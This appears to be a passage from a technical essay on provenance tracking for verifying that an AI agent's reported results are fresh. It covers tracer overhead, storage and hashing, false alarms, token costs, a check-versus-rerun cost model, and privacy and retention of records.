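Workflow systems usually record whole tasks instead of single file operations, so they have much less to log. *Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (2019) describes a sediment simulation that used about 1.4 million seconds of processor time. Provenance tracking took 0.3% of the total, and extracting data from the simulation's raw output took another 1.49%. The average task lasted seconds, and a separate machine did the most demanding recording.

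Flowcept also records whole function calls, so its overhead may be similarly small when each call is long, but the 0.3% figure comes from a different system. A team can measure Flowcept's overhead on its own work by timing the same run with its instrumentation setting on and off. According to Flowcept's documentation, the decorated functions run as if Flowcept weren't there when the setting is off.

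The overhead also depends on the design of the recording tool, especially on weak hardware. *ProvLight* (Valduriez and Antoniu, 2023) reports capturing and sending provenance 26 to 37 times faster than existing systems in tests on 64 small networked devices.

### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

Rattle's 7% and CamFlow's 45% do not show that Rattle is six times as efficient. The two figures differ in at least four ways besides the tool:

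- **Workload.** CamFlow doubled the time for one very short system call, from 0.39 to 0.78 microseconds, but added only 3% to the much slower job of starting a program. The overhead for a whole program depends on how often it makes such calls.
- **Measure.** Recording on a spare processor core adds processor time without necessarily delaying the program. Waiting for a disk delays the program but adds little processor time.
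- **Baseline.** Spall and colleagues compared Rattle with Make. CamFlow's developers compared some tests with an unmodified kernel and others with a kernel that contained CamFlow but had capture turned off.
- **Completeness.** In the tests by Houssel and colleagues, CamFlow lost about 95% of the expected records in the network workload and 96% in the file workload.

The lost records are the most serious problem for a freshness check. If the tool drops the entry for R1 reading preprocess.py, the check will miss the problem when the script changes. Lost records can also make a tool's overhead look low, because the tool saves the time it would have spent writing them. Another system in the same tests, eAudit, lost no records and added 5.9% overhead on the network workload and 12% on the file workload. But it writes a plain list of events, which another program has to link into a provenance graph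 later.

Grayson and colleagues recommend measuring the actual application where possible. For an agent's work, that means timing a typical run with and without provenance capture, then checking that the record contains every file the run is known to read.

Recording less also reduces the overhead, especially if the filter acts early. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and wanted records of process starts from only one. The overhead was 0.45% when the kernel ignored the other container from the beginning, 0.85% when the recording program examined and discarded that container's events, and 1.66% when they logged everything and filtered it afterwards. Similarly, an agent's tracer could watch only the runs whose results the agent might report.

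### Storage, hashing and lookup

A manifest of hashes for a run like R1 takes a few kilobytes. Traces are larger. LaForge's ranged from 2 MB for a 1.2-second build to 264 MB for LLVM. CamFlow wrote 12.45 kB for a single download of Google's home page, or 9.98 kB without directory and permission details. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* mentions colleagues who compressed CamFlow's records to 8% of their original size.

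Saved inputs usually take up far more space than records. If train.csv is 2 GB and a tool copies it for each of 100 runs, the copies fill 200 GB. A tool that stores each file under its content hash needs only one copy, as long as the data doesn't change. Copying also takes time. When Spall and colleagues built the Redis database with Rattle, saving files to a shared cache made the builds about 10% slower.

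Checking whether anything has changed is normally quick. LaForge took a median of 218 milliseconds to confirm that a finished build was up to date, compared with 5 milliseconds for the projects' usual tools. For LLVM, LaForge took 12.8 seconds and the usual tool took 4.8. Checking large datasets can take much longer. A program that hashes 1 GB per second needs two seconds for a 2 GB file but 33 minutes for 2 TB. It could compare sizes and modification times instead, as Nextflow does by default, but it might miss a change.

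Lookups can also slow down as the history grows. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* reports that query time grows with the size of the graph, so leaving out irrelevant events also speeds up checks. *HyProv* (2025) keeps the small, stable workflow description in a central store and the large execution logs in separate databases, and it answers provenance queries in under a second. A freshness check usually needs only a few records, which a program can find by their hashes.

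### False alarms and people's effort

Most build scripts leave out some inputs they need and declare others they don't, according to a talk abstract from SPLASH (2020), a programming conference. Unneeded inputs cause false alarms, and *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* points out that they also make steps wait for each other when they could run at the same time.

When Spall and colleagues rebuilt the text editor Vim at 35 successive commits, Make did unnecessary work at one commit and missed a change at another. In the first case, a developer changed a script that generates a header file, but the generated header stayed the same. Make recompiled everything that used the header, while Rattle compared the header's contents and skipped that work. In the second case, Make missed a change that Rattle detected, because the makefile didn't list the changed file. The omission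 seems to have done no harm that time, by luck.

Tracing also saves people from writing lists of inputs. Spall and colleagues needed 19 lines to build fsatrace with Rattle, compared with 46 in the original makefiles. In the *LaForge* study, ten lines replaced a makefile of almost 151 kB. Undergraduates new to the tool wrote three of the study's build scripts over a few days, and found that the hardest part was understanding the old scripts.

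Installing and maintaining a tracer takes effort too. Grayson and colleagues tried to run 15 provenance collectors and got nine working, but four of those failed on some workloads. CamFlow needs a modified Linux kernel, and Houssel and colleagues found that nobody was maintaining it any more. A small team could spend more staff time on such a tool than it saves in reruns. A script that writes a manifest is much easier to maintain, although somebody still has to specify which files matter.

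### Tokens

A program can store and check a long record without showing any of it to the agent. Suppose a full record takes 3,000 tokens and a short warning that results.json is stale takes 100. If the text stays in the context for 50 more model calls, the model processes 150,000 tokens for the full record and 5,000 for the warning. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the warning is still far cheaper.

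*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) makes the same distinction between saving a result and showing it to the model. The tool it describes saves what an agent has learned from reading code, and marks the affected results as invalid when the code changes. Reusing a saved result inside the tool adds no tokens, but routinely inserting summaries into the context can increase the cost. The tool can instead bring back saved evidence when the agent's software shortens the context, since the agent may have lost the original.

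On 20 tasks, the tool cut the total model cost from $132.65 to $108.75 with Codex and from $4.38 to $3.34 with another coding agent, OpenCode. Neither agent solved fewer tasks with it. Each setup ran only once per task, and the tool also changed how the agents searched and analysed code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from reusing evidence.

Showing a model too much of the record can also make its answers worse. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memories of 468 changing facts, such as which team an athlete plays for. Keeping every version of each fact took 995 entries, while overwriting old versions took about 468. Two memory setups ranked the same statement first for every question, but one also returned outdated statements further down. When the results had no dates, these outdated statements lowered the accuracy of the two models reading them by 29.5 and 65.6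 percentage points.

### When tracking saves time

Suppose an agent wants to cite an earlier result. It can rerun the work every time, which costs C. Or it can check the record and rerun only if the check flags the result as stale. If capture and checking cost h per use, and the check flags a share p of results, the average costs are:

```
rerun every time:        C
check, rerun if flagged: h + pC

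checking saves time when
    h + pC < C,   that is,   h < (1 − p)C
```

The time h that tracking adds to each use of a result includes a share of the slowdown during the original run. For example, if tracing adds 2 minutes to a run, the agent uses the result four times, and each check takes 1 minute, then h = 2/4 + 1 = 1.5 minutes.

Take this h and a rerun time of C = 40 minutes, both invented. For p, the EA-Graph test worlds give two values. A check of specific values and logic would flag about 17 of 96 behaviours, and a check of whole files about 88:

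| Method | Share flagged | Average cost per result | Time saved | Shortest rerun worth avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun every time | – | 40 minutes | – | – |
| Check whole files | 88 of 96 | 1.5 + 36.7 = 38.2 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Check specific values | 17 of 96 | 1.5 + 7.1 = 8.6 minutes | 31.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The last column is h/(1 − p), the rerun time at which checking takes as long as rerunning. With whole-file checks, tracking saves time only if a rerun takes more than 18 minutes. In this example, false alarms matter far more than the tracer's speed. Even a tracer that added no time would bring the whole-file method down only to 36.7 minutes.

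The example gives both methods the same h, but finer checks probably take longer. Hsu and colleagues make no claim about EA-Graph's efficiency, and their test version rehashes every anchor at each check. With these numbers, the finer check could take up to about 31 minutes per use and still match the whole-file check. The test worlds also contained a deliberate set of changes to shared files, so a team should measure p on its own projects.

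### The cost of a missed change

The rule so far assumes that every result the check leaves unflagged is fresh. Let m be the chance that a result is stale and the check misses it, and let L be the loss from reporting it, in the same units as C. The average cost of checking becomes:

```
h + pC + mL
```

Suppose the finer check misses a change in 1% of uses. If each miss leads to two hours of debugging, mL is 1.2 minutes and the average time per use is 9.8 minutes, far below the 40 minutes for rerunning every time. If a team builds on the wrong result and loses 100 hours, mL is 60 minutes and the average rises to 68.6 minutes. Rerunning every time then takes less time on average, provided the rerun starts from a clean copy and doesn't pick up the same stale input. With these numbers, the two methods break even when a miss loses about 52 hours.

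The chance of a missed change is also hard to measure, because the failure gives no signal. A team can estimate m by rerunning a random sample of the results its tool marked as fresh. But even if 300 reruns revealed no missed change, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). At 40 minutes each, those reruns would take 200 hours. When a mistake would have serious consequences, it is easier to rerun the work than to prove that the check is reliable enough.

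A tracer that loses records looks better on h and p, because it writes less and flags fewer results. Losing records increases only mL, which no overhead measurement includes.

### Privacy and retention

A full trace can contain private information that doesn't appear in the final report, such as prompts, customer records, passwords in command lines and access keys in environment variables. CARE and ReproZip save copies of the files a run reads, which could include a whole medical dataset.

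Even a short record can identify people. In an example from Flowcept's documentation, the record of a 1.5-second run includes the user name, machine type, code repository, current commit, random seed and a note that there were uncommitted changes. Most of this helps with checking freshness. Flowcept leaves the contents of stored data objects out of its reports, which is a sensible default for anything that other people or agents will read.

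Replacing data with its hash protects a large file quite well, but not a single guessable value. If an anchor stores the hash of one salary or diagnosis, anyone who sees the hash can try every plausible value until one matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this as long as the secret stays private. Keyed hashes matter more when anchors cover smaller pieces of data.

Provenance can also help protect personal data, because it shows where the data went. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* describes a program that continuously checks CamFlow's records for flows of personal data that break privacy rules. The program uses about 5% of the processor. If a patient asks a hospital to delete their data, a similar record could help find the cleaned datasets and saved runs that still contain it.

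Different parts of the record need different retention periods. A team can keep the hashes, versions and exit codes for as long as anyone relies on the claim, and delete prompts and raw traces after a few weeks unless somebody is investigating a problem. It should keep saved inputs for as long as it may need to repeat the run, if privacy rules allow. If the team stores private contents separately from a permanent log, it can delete them without breaking the log.

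### How much to record

The right amount of tracking depends mainly on how long the work takes to repeat and how much harm a stale result could do:

| Type of claim | What to record | Before reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap test | Code version including uncommitted changes, command, exit code, number of tests run | Run the test again on the final code |
| Long experiment | A full manifest, the seed and environment, and a light file trace; save the inputs | Compare hashes, and rerun only the steps that have changed |
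| High-stakes claim | Everything above, written by a service that the agent can't alter | Have a separate runner repeat the work from a clean copy |

For a ten-second test, a check with the finer method's false-alarm rate saves time only if it takes less than about eight seconds per use. Rerunning the test is simpler and catches some changes the record would have missed. The short record is still needed to show which version the new result belongs to.

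A tracer with a 5% overhead adds 36 minutes to a 12-hour experiment. It makes up for the added time if it prevents one unnecessary rerun for every 20 experiments, and it may also reveal an input that nobody declared.

A second run is worth the computing time when an error could do serious harm, such as when a hospital will use a classifier's reported accuracy to decide whether to adopt it. The second run protects against changes that the record missed, and the full record helps people find the cause if the two runs disagree. If a second run would take weeks, the team can repeat the faster steps, such as scoring the saved predictions, and state in the report which steps nobody has repeated.
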